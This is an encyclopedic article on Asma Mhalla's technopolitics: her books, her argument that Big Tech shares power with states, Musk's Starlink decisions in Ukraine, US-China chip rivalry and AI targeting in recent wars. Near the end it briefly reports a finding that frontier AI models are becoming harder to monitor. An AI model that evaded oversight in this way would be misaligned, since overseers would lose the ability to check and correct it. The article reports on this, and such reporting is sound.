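# Asma Mhalla on AI, Big Tech and political power

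## Who Asma Mhalla is and what she means by technopolitics

Asma Mhalla (born in Tunis in 1984) is a French-Tunisian political scientist. She writes about the political power of large technology companies and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in surveillance, influence and war. She has published two books in French, *Technopolitique* (2024) and *Cyberpunk* (2025), and appears often in the French media. Her central claim is that the largest technology companies, which she calls Big Tech, now exercise power together with the strongest states, and that this makes the people who use their services targets and participants in conflict. She calls this work technopolitics, an existing word that she uses in her own sense.

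### Career and posts

Mhalla studied at ESCP, a French business school, and worked in investment banking at BNP Paribas until 2016. She then began to read Bernard Harcourt, an American legal theorist who writes on digital surveillance, and published her first essay on digital policy in the *Huffington Post*. She later collaborated with him.

Asma Mhalla had a doctorate in political studies when her first book, *Technopolitique* (2024), appeared, according to Seuil's press release. Her publisher also listed her as a researcher at the Laboratoire d'anthropologie politique, run jointly by the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences in Paris, and the CNRS, the French national research centre. She studies new forms of power between states and technology companies. Her biography for Les Rencontres Économiques, a 2023 economics conference, also lists the governance of social networks, the ideological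 side of AI and technological sovereignty among her research topics. She teaches at Sciences Po, a political science university in Paris, and at the engineering school École polytechnique, whose magazine Polytechnique Insights also lists teaching at Columbia University's Global Centers.

Sources differ on her exact titles. In an undated interview, Souveraine Tech's *L'État n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps* introduced her as a *maître de conférences* (a permanent academic rank in French universities) at Sciences Po. The official record of a parliamentary hearing in December 2022, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2022), calls her only an *enseignante* (teacher), and the other biographies agree. Sources also describe her New York University post differently. Her American publisher, on Seven Stories Press' page for *Cyberpunk*, calls her a current Research Fellow there, while Mhalla's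 own Substack profile says that she "served as a Visiting Fellow at NYU in 2026". Her own account, which puts the fellowship in the past, is probably more reliable.

### Commentator, teacher and adviser

Mhalla's largest media project is "CyberPouvoirs" ("Cyber powers"), a series she produced and presented on the public radio station France Inter in the summer of 2023. Most of her other media appearances are interviews. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she told the broadcaster TV5 Monde that Ukraine had won the information war. When *Technopolitique* was released, she gave a series of interviews between February and April 2024 to outlets including *Madame Figaro*, the Belgian business daily *L'Echo*, *La Tribune*, France Inter and the radio station RTL. She has also given a talk for TED en Français, the French-language branch of TED.

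In 2026 she also started a newsletter, "Dangerous Ideas", which had more than 2,800 subscribers by the autumn, and went on a speaking tour that took her to Madrid, Milan and Brussels in September. *What If the Future Does Not Need You?* (2026), an essay she wrote during that tour, describes how she sees her job unusually directly. Researchers at AI companies had been warning in public that advanced AI might kill humanity within the decade. Mhalla answered that she is no data scientist, has no idea how likely extinction is and is content to suspend judgement. As a political scientist, she studies which stories the fear produces, which institutions it weakens and which forms of power it makes attractive.

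In the same essay, Mhalla sets the warnings about AI beside the 43.8% that the far-right party AfD won in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September, and beside polling for nationalist parties in Italy and France. She denies that AI makes anyone vote for these parties. In her reading, people on all sides are asking themselves whether the coming world will have a place for them, and this question links the events. The comparison is suggestive, but she offers no evidence that the voters and the people worried about AI share this feeling, so the connection remains a hypothesis. She also says that until then she had spoken publicly only on subjects where she felt she had standing.

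According to Seuil, Mhalla advises institutions on technology policy. She has also testified before French parliamentarians. In interviews, she often gives practical advice on how to handle information online. Her media role is best described as that of a commentator, though she argues for particular outcomes on questions of democracy and regulation.

### The two books

Seuil published *Technopolitique. Comment la technologie fait de nous des soldats* ("How technology makes soldiers of us") on 23 February 2024, and Points published a paperback in 2025. Chiara Bongiovanni translated it into Italian as *Tecnopolitica*. The book covers AI, social networks, war, surveillance and the power of technology companies, and ends with proposals for democratic reform.

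*Cyberpunk. Le nouveau système totalitaire* ("The new totalitarian system"), published by Seuil in 2025, argues that control through digital infrastructure is producing a new kind of regime. It is being translated more widely than the first book. C.H. Beck scheduled the German edition for 9 July 2026, and the German bookseller Schweitzer lists it as 137 pages long and Mhalla's first book in German. Simon Pare has translated it into English for Seven Stories Press, which is due to publish it on 9 March 2027, according to Massive Bookshop's listing.

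Seven Stories Press says the book has sold more than 50,000 copies in France. Booksellers repeat this figure, but it comes from the publisher's promotional copy and is not backed by an independent count. In March 2026 the book won the Prix de la Contre-Allée, worth 5,000 euros. It won by an absolute majority in the second round of voting, according to the Institut histoire et lumières de la pensée's announcement (2026). The jury's nine members came from literary and intellectual life and included the historian Élisabeth Roudinesco, who was its president, the historian Benjamin Stora and the sociologist Gisèle Sapiro.

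Reviewers abroad have disagreed more. The Leipziger Zeitung (2026) accepted her account of corporations that have taken over the state as a plain description of the present. In *Možgani na povodcu* (2026) ("Brains on a leash"), an article for the Slovenian weekly *Mladina*, Tobias Becker wrote that *Cyberpunk* leaves readers unsure whether it is a great success or complete nonsense, and called it a muddled theory for a world that is itself going mad.

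### What technopolitics means

In the introduction to her first book, also included in the Italian edition, *Tecnopolitica*, Mhalla says that the word "technopolitics" appeared in English from 2010 onwards and more rarely in French. She says it first meant mastering digital tools, especially social networks, to mobilise citizens for political ends. Activists who organise on Facebook to fill a square practise technopolitics in this sense, and the word suggests hope that citizens can gain power.

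Mhalla uses "technopolitics" for the study of large political and ideological systems and of how technology changes them. The two senses of the word lead to different questions about the same protest. Someone interested in mobilisation would ask how the protesters found each other and what the network allowed them to do. Mhalla would ask who owns the network, which governments depend on the owner or put pressure on it, and what idea of society the network's design favours.

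The word is older than she suggests. The historian Gabrielle Hecht used it in *The Radiance of France* (1998), a study of the French nuclear programme, for the practice of designing or using technology to pursue political goals. Hecht's meaning is closer to Mhalla's than the activist one is, which makes Mhalla's break with earlier usage look smaller.

Mhalla argues for a separate field because large technology companies, and states that act through digital tools, are hard to classify. An economist sees market power, a lawyer sees gaps in the rules, and a scholar of international relations sees rivalry between countries. Mhalla thinks each misses what the others see, so she wants to combine economics, law, philosophy, political theory, international relations, history and the study of technology. She adds that entities that used to be distinct are entering a "symbiosis", a fusion in which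 they survive and evolve together. She considers this more radical and more dangerous than an overlap.

Mhalla fears for democratic self-government. When Souveraine Tech asked her about sovereignty, she defined it as the capacity of a people to determine itself under given rules and a given political structure, such as representative democracy and the rule of law. She declined to define it as supreme power because of where that idea can lead.

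Mhalla also insists on distinguishing criticism of technology, which she calls technocriticism, from fear of it, which she calls technophobia. She writes that technopolitics owes something to the critical tradition but has to keep some distance from its object. She wants to calm irrational fears and "prefabricated" panic so that readers can reason about what is happening. She also wants to hold on to the promise of scientific progress, knowledge and justice, and rejecting technology outright would mean giving up much of that. She attaches a condition taken from the French philosopher Paul Virilio, that people get beyond their own propaganda.

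Her vocabulary makes the distinction harder to keep. She promises in her book to avoid an apocalyptic tone, but tells readers in its subtitle that technology is turning them into soldiers. The sociologist Dominique Boullier complained in the online journal *AOC* in April 2024 of a "hyperbolic style" in which prefixes such as "hyper", "big" and "meta" pile up without precise definitions. The complaint has some merit, since an alarming term without clear limits can produce the fear she wants to replace with argument.

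Mhalla calls her book "necessarily subjective". She presents it as her own political vision of a whole system rather than an expert's technical study, in an area between technology and politics that she regards as largely unexplored. She accepts the risk of being wrong that comes with thinking in new categories. This is candid, but hard to reconcile with her description of technopolitics as a discipline. Other people can learn a discipline and use its methods to check a result, but her definition names the subjects to be combined without giving a method for combining them. Her books are easier to judge as political essays. Many of their claims concern facts, such as what a company controls or what a government buys, and can be checked against the evidence whatever the author's point of view.

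### Total Technology

The most ambitious idea in the introduction is Total Technology. Mhalla defines it as the idea that technology carries a total political and ideological project, because of its will to power and to unlimited control. The project is "total" because it extends to the economy, the state, war and private life at once, which is why she thinks no single discipline can grasp it.

The definition does not specify whose project it is. Read literally, it attributes a will to technology itself. On a more modest reading, the will belongs to the people and organisations that build and deploy the technology, and their aims become part of the tools that everyone else has to use. Mhalla's later writing supports the modest reading. In her September 2026 essay, she says that people keep attributing a progressive direction to technologies when they have none, and that the most advanced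 tools can serve very old ideas of nation and order. If a technology can serve different political projects, the ambition for control has to come from the people pursuing those projects.

Even then, the claim is a strong one. It is easy to show that a company sells advertising, cloud computing and military services, but it may do so simply to make money. Showing that these businesses belong to a single project of control takes evidence about what the company's leaders intend or about an effect the businesses have in common.

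### The technological shock

Mhalla describes the present situation as a "technological shock". In an interview with Politique Internationale, a French foreign affairs journal, she named micro-targeting, speed and the rise of Big Tech as its three characteristics.

Micro-targeting means using personal data to single out individuals. Mhalla says companies and governments used to think in terms of organisations or segments of the population. They can now collect so much data about each person that those with access to it study behaviour almost as entomologists study insects. She would worry less if the practice stayed within advertising, but the same data can be used to influence political opinions and social or cultural choices. Companies and governments can themselves be studied in this way. Her argument is stronger on access to individuals than on influence over them, because a message can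 reach the right person without changing their opinion, and the interview includes no measure of how often minds change.

The second characteristic, which she calls hyper-speed, comes from Virilio, who made speed central to his work before digital technology became widespread. Mhalla takes from him the idea that instant communication leaves people no time to step back and think. False news can spread before anyone has checked it, and new innovations arrive before critics have caught up with the last ones. She doubts that rationing screen time is technically workable and recommends a modest remedy she calls "cooling off", a pause of a few seconds to ask whether a piece of content is valid, where it comes from and what it is meant to achieve. She calls this habit "cognitive hygiene". She also concedes that social inequality leaves some young people more exposed than others, which limits how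 much a personal habit can do.

Mhalla adds that speed operates in a system that has become "dual". Dual-use technology ordinarily means technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a drone that can film a harvest or guide artillery. Mhalla extends the word to cover the public and the private, and the individual and society as a whole, with constant interaction between them. Her example is influencers, who start out playfully in a small circle and soon reach a large public with aims they are less open about. This wider sense captures how quickly a private pastime can become politically important, but nearly any popular technology would fit it. The narrower sense is more useful for deciding whether a particular tool has been used in war.

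Unlike the other two characteristics, the rise of Big Tech concerns who holds the technology. These companies began as private businesses with a technical speciality, but Mhalla told Politique Internationale that they have become "systemic players", able to enter almost any sector and to influence political, social and cultural life. She considers them new because they are active in diplomacy, security and war, which states used to regard as their own fields, and not just because of their size. She describes the world tour that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made in 2023 to promote the adoption of ChatGPT as diplomatic, and she says that when Elon Musk speaks, audiences hear something close to a head of government. She attaches more weight to a less visible change, as these companies become key suppliers to the state apparatus. She uses the term "Big States" for the governments that work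 most closely with them and use their tools to pursue power.

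## Big Tech and the Big State: how companies and governments share power

Mhalla's argument that companies and governments now share power begins with public purchasing. Governments lack money and technical skill, she told Souveraine Tech, so they hand many of their projects to private firms. The supplier can treat the state as just another market, to be served if it is profitable. The state comes to depend on whichever firm knows the product best. A French supplier can create this dependence as easily as an American one, so she thinks technological sovereignty depends on more than a company's nationality.

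One example is the Health Data Hub, a French platform that pools medical data. The government chose Microsoft to host it and later promised to take the data back. Mhalla objected to the choice on industrial and political grounds, but she blamed the state more than the company. She said the state had behaved like a project manager and picked the quick, ready-made offer that needed the least effort. She accepted that the American services performed better in the short run, but argued that a state that always buys this way never builds its own digital industry.

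The same dependence exists in Washington, according to *Infrastructural Capture*, a policy analysis from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs. Technology companies fund the research that shapes the political agenda, pay for fellows who help draft laws, and own the platforms that agencies work on. *Infrastructural Capture* warns that unless the government intervenes, these dependencies could develop into state capture, in which private interests steer public decisions.

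The second step of the argument is that dependence gives the companies political weight. A chapter of *Technopolitique* covers their financial, diplomatic and military power. Financial power is the easiest to document. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, Anu Bradford (2026), a law professor at Columbia University, reports that the six largest American technology companies had revenues of nearly $2 trillion and profits of $500 billion in 2024. Bradford adds that the chipmaker Nvidia was briefly worth more than $5 trillion in 2025, which is more than the annual output of all but three countries. This comparison overstates Nvidia's size, because market value includes all expected future profits, while a country's output covers a single year. The companies also have military power in Ukraine, where Microsoft helps fend off Russian cyberattacks and Google built an app that warns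 civilians of air raids.

States then use this capacity for their own purposes. Mhalla told Souveraine Tech that the American tech giants are the "armed wings" of the United States in its contest with China. She also fears that governments are tempted to use the same tools for mass surveillance at home because it has become so cheap.

Mhalla concludes that sovereignty is now divided. A government that cannot fight, communicate or keep its records without a company has lost some of its decision-making power to that company. In the Souveraine Tech interview, she called this a "functional continuum" between states and platforms and added that it had to be judged case by case. In the introduction to *Technopolitique*, she later went further, presenting the companies as the "alter ego" of the Big States and describing an organic fusion. The earlier claim is easier to defend because it allows for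 a company being strong in relation to one government and weak in relation to another.

### The two-headed Leviathan

In its press release for *Technopolitique*, Seuil gave the best-known image of this arrangement, writing that the ambivalent ties between Big Tech and the Big State had produced a new, two-headed Leviathan with a limitless desire for power. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape violence and insecurity by submitting to a single sovereign with undivided power.

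A second head therefore changes the original idea a good deal. People accept a single sovereign because someone has to have the last word, and a creature with two heads has no obvious way to settle a disagreement between them. The image also fits badly with the word "fusion", since a fused body can't disagree with itself. Seuil's text leaves room for disagreement, describing the companies as both central to American power against China and disruptive to democracy.

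The catalogue summary of Mhalla's *Cyberpunk* (2025) identifies the two heads as Donald Trump and Elon Musk, one running the show and the other coding the system. Naming two men makes the image more vivid but less durable, because they can fall out quickly, while a government needs years to replace its satellites or its cloud provider.

### What counts as a Big State

Mhalla defines a Big State as one that works closely with Big Tech and relies heavily on technology to pursue power. She told Politique Internationale that the American and Chinese models are "very similar" in this respect. In the same answer, she named Russia, China and, to some extent, India as techno-authoritarian states that push surveillance to the limit, and contrasted them with countries that still have safeguards, such as France. She did not place the United States in either group.

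Neither condition concerns courts, elections or a free press, so a dictatorship and a democracy can both meet them. The two statements are compatible if "Big State" describes what a government can do and "techno-authoritarian" describes how little the law restrains it. On that reading, though, "very similar" covers only capacity and leaves out most of what people want to know when they compare the US and Chinese governments.

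It also leaves out whether the company or the state is in charge. Companies and the state work closely together in both China and the United States, but the Chinese state commands its companies in a way that the American state does not. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reads China's crackdown on the internet company Alibaba as a signal that no company can rival the authority of the Communist Party. The United States relies on its largest companies for economic strength, defence and intelligence, and has been ambivalent about controlling them. Bradford describes a similar difference in AI regulation. Chinese developers must keep their language models within the limits of state censorship, while the American industry has so far managed to block binding rules.

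The concept could also cover too many countries. Mhalla mentions Britain, where she says projects with Microsoft have almost become programmes of national importance. If close cooperation were enough, nearly every rich country would be a Big State, including France with its health data. The term is more useful for states that can use their own companies' power against other countries, whereas Britain and France are mostly customers. Mhalla does not make this distinction in the interview, but her remark about armed wings implies something like it.

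Her confidence in French safeguards also needs qualifying. In *La sommation technologique*, Irénée Régnauld (2026) writes that American immigration officers use facial recognition on their phones every day, and that French police already have such tools and use them illegally. He relies on a March 2026 investigation by the French news organisation Disclose. French law still gives courts and journalists a basis for challenging the police. But because officers ignore that law, the difference between the two kinds of state is less clear than Mhalla's contrast suggests.

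### Elon Musk, Starlink and X

Musk is Mhalla's main example of a company owner who acts like a state. In February 2024 she told *Madame Figaro* that people should take him seriously as a first-rank geopolitical actor, not a clown. In her Spanish-language article *Musk 3t*, she reconstructs his political agenda from his most controversial tweets and attributes to him a three-part doctrine of economic trolling, total technology and technopolitics. She calls him a right-wing anarchist who is reinventing the panopticon, a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate, on a global scale. Tweets are weak evidence for a doctrine because they show what Musk wants an audience to hear, and his satellites are a better guide to what he can do.

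Elon Musk activated Starlink, the satellite internet service of his rocket company SpaceX, in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion, following a request for support (Sheftalovich, 2022, *Elon Musk activates Starlink satellites in Ukraine following request for support*, Politico, 27 February). The Ukrainian army came to rely on it for battlefield communications and for flying drones.

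The most disputed episode concerns a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet at Crimea. In September 2023, reports circulated that Musk had told engineers to switch Starlink off in the area to stop the attack. According to Fortune (2023), Musk denied this, saying that Starlink had never been active in those regions and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing. He said he had refused a request to extend the service because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". The German broadcaster DW also describes a refusal to activate Starlink. Bradford repeats the claim that Musk cut the connection, but the BBC headline in her footnote has him saying that he "withheld" it.

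The evidence better supports the version in which Musk refused to extend the service. This affects how harshly one judges him, since refusing to extend a service is not the same as sabotaging an operation that depends on it. It matters much less to Mhalla's argument, because in both versions a businessman in another country decided whether an army could use his network for an attack.

In early 2026 he used the same power in Ukraine's favour. Russian forces had been using Starlink to steer long-range drones, one of which reached central Kyiv. According to *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* (2026), the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, took the evidence directly to Musk, Ukrainian officials offered Musk's team a plan to block the Russians, and SpaceX began to carry it out. By August President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had given Musk the Order of Freedom, one of Ukraine's highest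 honours. Kyiv now hoped to use Starlink to guide drones inside Russian airspace, and Howard (2026), in *Will Elon Musk give Ukraine Starlink's eyes over Russia?*, asked whether the medal would help persuade him. Governments usually offer appeals, evidence and decorations to one another, so Mhalla's description of Musk as a geopolitical actor is accurate here.

Musk has much less power over Washington than over Ukraine, which has to ask him for help. The US government can give him orders, though it seldom does. An expert interviewed by The National (2024) pointed out that the government is SpaceX's largest customer, licenses its rockets and satellites, and controls Starlink's access to the American market. It could constrain the company if it wished. DW reports that Trump has threatened to switch off Starlink in Ukraine. In Gaza, aid organisations and a field hospital use the service, but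 Israeli security concerns keep most civilians from using it. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Musk offered Venezuelans a month of free internet.

X, formerly Twitter, also gives Musk influence over voters. Bradford reports that he spent more than $250 million on Trump's 2024 campaign and used X to flood his 200 million followers with pro-Trump messages. Before Germany's 2025 election, he raised the AfD's visibility on the network. These figures measure his reach, but how many votes he changed is unknown. Still, few arms suppliers have also owned a network where citizens of the countries they supply discuss politics.

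Musk's AI company xAI bought X in 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. One company now launches American military satellites, carries Ukraine's battlefield communications, runs a major social network and develops the Grok AI models. This strengthens Mhalla's case for treating Musk's ventures as a single system. It may also give Washington more leverage, because pressure on SpaceX's launch contracts now also puts pressure on the owner of X.

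### The objections of Boullier and Régnauld

Dominique Boullier's review in *AOC* criticised *Technopolitique* for its inflated vocabulary, lack of investigation and inconsistent treatment of economics, technology and international affairs. Régnauld objected in the online magazine *LVSL* in May 2024 that Mhalla was reluctant to name the people, companies and governments responsible, which left a vague opposition between "us" and "them".

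Régnauld's objection is only partly fair to Mhalla's wider work. In interviews she names Musk, Sam Altman and Microsoft, and she says the investor Peter Thiel established the far right in part of the Silicon Valley elite. But naming prominent people does not by itself explain who is responsible for a decision. Responsibility can be traced in the case of the Health Data Hub, where a government made a particular choice for identifiable reasons and could have chosen differently. Attributing everything to "Big Tech" and "Big State" hides decisions of this kind. In his 2026 book, Régnauld insists that the technology sector is not an ideological bloc, and asks who its reactionary actors are and through which channels they gain influence in France. He also warns that Europeans who denounce only American "colonisation" let themselves believe that the problem comes from elsewhere.

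In an academic review, Erika Pirić (2025) made a similar complaint about Mhalla's later book, *Cyberpunk*, criticising its loose terminology and its black-and-white opposition of "us" and "them".

### Technofeudalism and what governments can still do

The French economist Cédric Durand gives a similar account but sees a different balance of power. In *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille* ("Technofeudalism is a tinpot Leviathan"), he argues that power is moving from public institutions to the companies. The companies first monopolise knowledge and centralise the algorithms that coordinate people's activities. Where no public authority resists, they then gain the power to organise social life and more influence over how people behave.

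The word "feudal" refers to how these companies make money. In Durand's account, ordinary capitalists invest to cut costs or meet new demand, while technofeudal ones invest to control a whole field of activity, so that others depend on them and have to pay. Each use of a Microsoft or Google service also supplies data that improves the service, which makes it harder to leave.

For the political side of his argument, Durand cites two decrees that Trump signed on inauguration day in January 2025. One revoked an order that had required developers of risky AI systems to share their safety tests with the government. The other set up the Department of Government Efficiency under Musk and gave it access to every federal agency's unclassified data. In Durand's view, the companies escaped government supervision while one of their owners began to supervise federal employees. He sees a state that is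 losing its independence, whereas Mhalla describes the Big State as a strong partner with ambitions of its own.

Durand offers a mechanism that Mhalla lacks, but he has more to prove, because he must show that the economy no longer runs on ordinary capitalist lines. The writer Evgeny Morozov disputes this. Durand replies in Contretemps that Morozov looks at individual firms and misses the stagnation around them. He says net private investment in the eurozone, Britain and the United States collapsed after 2008 and has not recovered. His figures stop in 2024, however, and Bradford expects four companies alone to spend close to $700 billion on AI in 2026, so the stagnation may not last.

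Mhalla and Durand both have to answer Bradford's main point that governments keep the power to coerce. A technology company cannot complete a merger that the authorities oppose or sell a service that the law forbids. It can obey or leave the market. Altman once hinted that OpenAI might stay out of the European Union because of its rules, but withdrew the threat within days. Bradford quotes the political scientist Stephen Walt, who asked which of Facebook and France will still exist in a hundred years.

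She thinks that governments often lack the will to use this power. American companies present themselves as indispensable in the race with China, and lawmakers who believe them hesitate to impose limits. Mhalla's view is closer to this than her imagery suggests. She told Souveraine Tech that no law prevents France from stopping a digital service, as Russia did with Twitter, if it accepts the consequences. A state that can lawfully do this is still legally sovereign, but it can no longer use that power without serious consequences.

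### When company and government disagree

If companies and the state had really fused, there should be little open conflict between them. Facebook's plan for a digital currency called Libra is one test of this. The company wanted its more than two billion users to be able to send money around the world cheaply, and it expected to profit from the fees and the data. Durand recounts how American lawmakers, the Treasury and the central bank had stopped the project by 2021 because they feared for financial stability and possibly for the dollar. In 2025 Trump reversed the policy by ordering rules that would favour private cryptocurrencies and barring a public digital currency. The government had the same legal powers both times, and the policy changed because of an election.

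The break between Trump and Musk is a harder test of Mhalla's account, since her later work treats their alliance as the model of the new power. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The government could not easily replace the spacecraft, nor could SpaceX easily replace its largest customer. They depended on each other but wanted different things, which fits the two heads in Mhalla's image better than the single body. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* calls such partners "frenemies" and warns, as Mhalla does, that a few of them decide behind closed doors which technologies a society gets.

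Verfassungsblog (2025), an online journal of constitutional law, compares the quarrel with the history of the companies that European states chartered to build their empires. The companies' interests usually matched those of the state, but not always. Some American colonies began as companies and later rebelled against Britain. The British East India Company ruled territory and commanded armies until the British state took it over, which was not inevitable. Companies with diplomatic and military power are therefore less new than Mhalla claims, and when states shared sovereignty with them in the past, sometimes the company prevailed and sometimes the state did.

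## Artificial intelligence as an instrument of power, and Europe's response

On 15 May 2024, Mhalla presented her argument about companies and states to the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly, which was holding hearings on AI and international relations. Charles Thibout, a political scientist writing a thesis on Google and the state, testified with her. According to the Assembly's official record, *Compte rendu n° 55* (2024), she asked the deputies to stay calm about the "sometimes hysterical" talk surrounding AI, some of which she said came from Silicon Valley. She saw the rivalry between the United States and China as the underlying issue.

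### Chips and the rivalry with China

Mhalla advised the committee to study AI along its value chain, the series of things a country needs before it can run a model. Advanced chips come near the start, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A government that withholds these chips from a rival slows everything the rival would build with them, which is how she explained the American measures against China. For the same reason, she called AI infrastructure first and a tool second.

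She also described AI as both soft and hard power. She argued that ChatGPT exerts soft power, or influence through attraction, by carrying American values abroad. As evidence, she cited Sam Altman's appearance before Congress in May 2023, when, by her account, he presented the spread of OpenAI's products as a way to protect Western democratic values. His testimony shows how he wanted lawmakers to see OpenAI, but not whether ChatGPT's users come to share American views. Her case for hard power is stronger, because armies in Ukraine and Gaza were already using AI.

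Some details of her account are wrong, though they don't affect her point about chips. She said that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, introduced "de-risking" in a 2022 speech, and that the more European idea of "decoupling" later softened it. But decoupling, a general separation of two economies, is harsher than de-risking, which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promoted in 2023. Mhalla also dated the rivalry to 2008 and the presidency of Barack Obama, who took office in 2009.

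Chinese rules on AI put national security and social control first, and she expected this political control to hold China back. She told the committee that a state that closes off its technology also slows its development. In late 2026, China's best models still trail the American ones, but only by months, and the chip shortage could explain that gap just as well as censorship.

### Thibout and the loyalty of companies

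Thibout agreed that companies and the state are hard to separate, but he gave the state the leading role. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a system that would predict an aircraft's path from its sound, so that gunners could shoot it down. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency spent millions of dollars a year on AI, some of it in laboratories at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Google's founders did part of their early research with money from public bodies, including the defence department. If Thibout is right, much of the technology companies use came out of a field that belonged to states, whereas Mhalla tends to suggest that companies entered that field only recently. He went too far in adding that only a state can invest on this scale, because the largest technology companies now do so.

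The two witnesses differed more sharply over whom the companies would obey in a crisis. Mhalla cited a Google cloud service that France could disconnect completely in a serious dispute with the United States to argue against demonising American suppliers. Thibout doubted that the companies could detach themselves from Washington. He recalled that in 2018 Google withdrew from a Pentagon contract to give drones automatic image recognition after pressure from its employees. In the same month it signed an AI partnership with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has close links to the Chinese military. American defence chiefs all but accused Google of treason, and American companies began to pull out of China.

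A dispute in 2026 tested his view. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set limits on their military use. After a stand-off over those limits, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a national security supply-chain risk on 4 March. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) argues in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* that a private company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. Companies can therefore defy Washington, though with serious consequences. But Anthropic was defending its own limits, not a foreign customer, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Google would keep a French cloud running against an American order.

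### Silicon Valley's promises and warnings

Mhalla devotes the third chapter of *Technopolitique* to Silicon Valley's cultural and ideological battles over AI, and titles one part "Marx 4.0". She made a similar joke in her testimony to the deputies, saying that Altman and Musk are reinventing Marx as a good-natured kind of post-capitalism. In her account, AI creates the wealth, and its owners hand out a universal basic income to keep the social peace while they set off to conquer the world and the universe. She called the two men oddballs, but warned that they have billions and can raise more.

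Her objection concerns who distributes the money. Citizens can use their votes to defend a basic income passed by a parliament, but if a company provides the income, its owner can end it at will. She added that part of the American technology elite was beginning to lean towards the alt-right, a theme she developed in *Cyberpunk*.

Mhalla was calmer than Thibout about employment. He feared a social catastrophe and said the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected AI to eliminate 60% of jobs in the United States. The IMF actually expected AI to affect 60% of jobs in the richest countries, as the left-wing deputy Ersilia Soudais had told the same hearing, and that figure includes jobs that change or become more productive. Mhalla answered with a forecast of a 5% net loss of jobs, which she attributed to the International Labour Organization, and pointed out that automation in Germany and Japan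 in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused mass unemployment. She also said that early productivity gains in large European companies had been modest. The committee's chairman, Jean-Louis Bourlanges, replied that a slow start does not rule out a later acceleration. Her evidence is now less persuasive than his caution because it concerned the much weaker models of 2024.

In her September 2026 essay, Mhalla left open whether AI could destroy humanity and treated warnings that it could as stories with political effects. The claim that these warnings serve the companies issuing them is separate from the claim that they are false, and both remain to be examined.

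The first claim has some support. A 2023 AFP report in Prothom Alo, *The fight over a dangerous ideology shaping AI debate*, noted that Musk and Altman stood to benefit from the warnings they had signed. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), the economist Cecilia Rikap says that people who find AI wonderful and people who find it horrible both make it look extremely powerful, and stop asking who develops it and why. She also thinks that loud figures such as Musk distract from the deeper roots of corporate power, an objection that applies to much of Mhalla's work.

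Other critics trace the warnings to a shared ideology. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including on the risk of extinction, should outweigh present concerns. It also criticises industry leaders for treating superintelligence as inevitable, which would leave the public little to decide. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it belong to the same futurist faith.

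*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* points out, however, that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or minimised the risk of extinction. The warnings came from the leaders of specialised AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman toned his down as pressure from investors and regulators grew. If the warnings were mainly good for business, he would have had a reason to strengthen them. The article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors take extinction risk seriously, but readers can check the executives' public statements.

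A warning may be true even if it helps the company that issues it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Mhalla's reading of these warnings can explain why a government repeats them, but it cannot establish how dangerous the technology is.

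### Hyperwar in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Mhalla is less reserved about hyperwar, a danger that armies are already creating. Another chapter of *Technopolitique* covers this kind of war, which AI and automation speed up until human decision-making struggles to keep pace. She told the committee that AI was a fuel for conventional firepower, but did not use the word "hyperwar" there. She similarly told Politique Internationale that technology supports traditional warfare and does not replace it.

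She told the deputies that both sides use AI in Ukraine, and that the American companies helping the Ukrainians include Palantir and Clearview AI. Her example from Gaza was Israeli targeting software. Habsora, or the Gospel, picks out buildings and equipment, while Lavender singles out people from their contacts, messages and movements. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, a team of intelligence officers might once have found 50 targets in a year, while the Gospel can produce 100 in less than two weeks. Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential targets in the first six weeks of the war.

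Mhalla said that such tools revive the "old impossible dream" of surgical strikes. She argued that precision depends on a political choice as well as on the software. If commanders accept enough civilian deaths for each target, a system that finds targets quickly can become, in her words, a weapon of mass destruction. She is stretching the term, which normally refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but she is right that faster targeting can kill more civilians even when each strike hits its target.

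Her claim about speed is well supported. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024), in *From Ukraine to Gaza*, found that AI had cut the time for human firing decisions to a few seconds. De Roucy-Rochegonde later wrote that Lavender's operators had a few tens of seconds to approve a target, which is hardly enough time to check where the information came from.

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a larger test. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, grew out of the Pentagon project that Google left in 2018. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that the attackers used it to strike more than 900 targets in twelve hours. That is an average of one every 48 seconds. Staff can prepare targets in advance and check several at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

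On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports 168 dead, most of them schoolgirls, while Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports about 120 children killed. The figures may be compatible, since the second counts only children. Amnesty International attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged as outdated.

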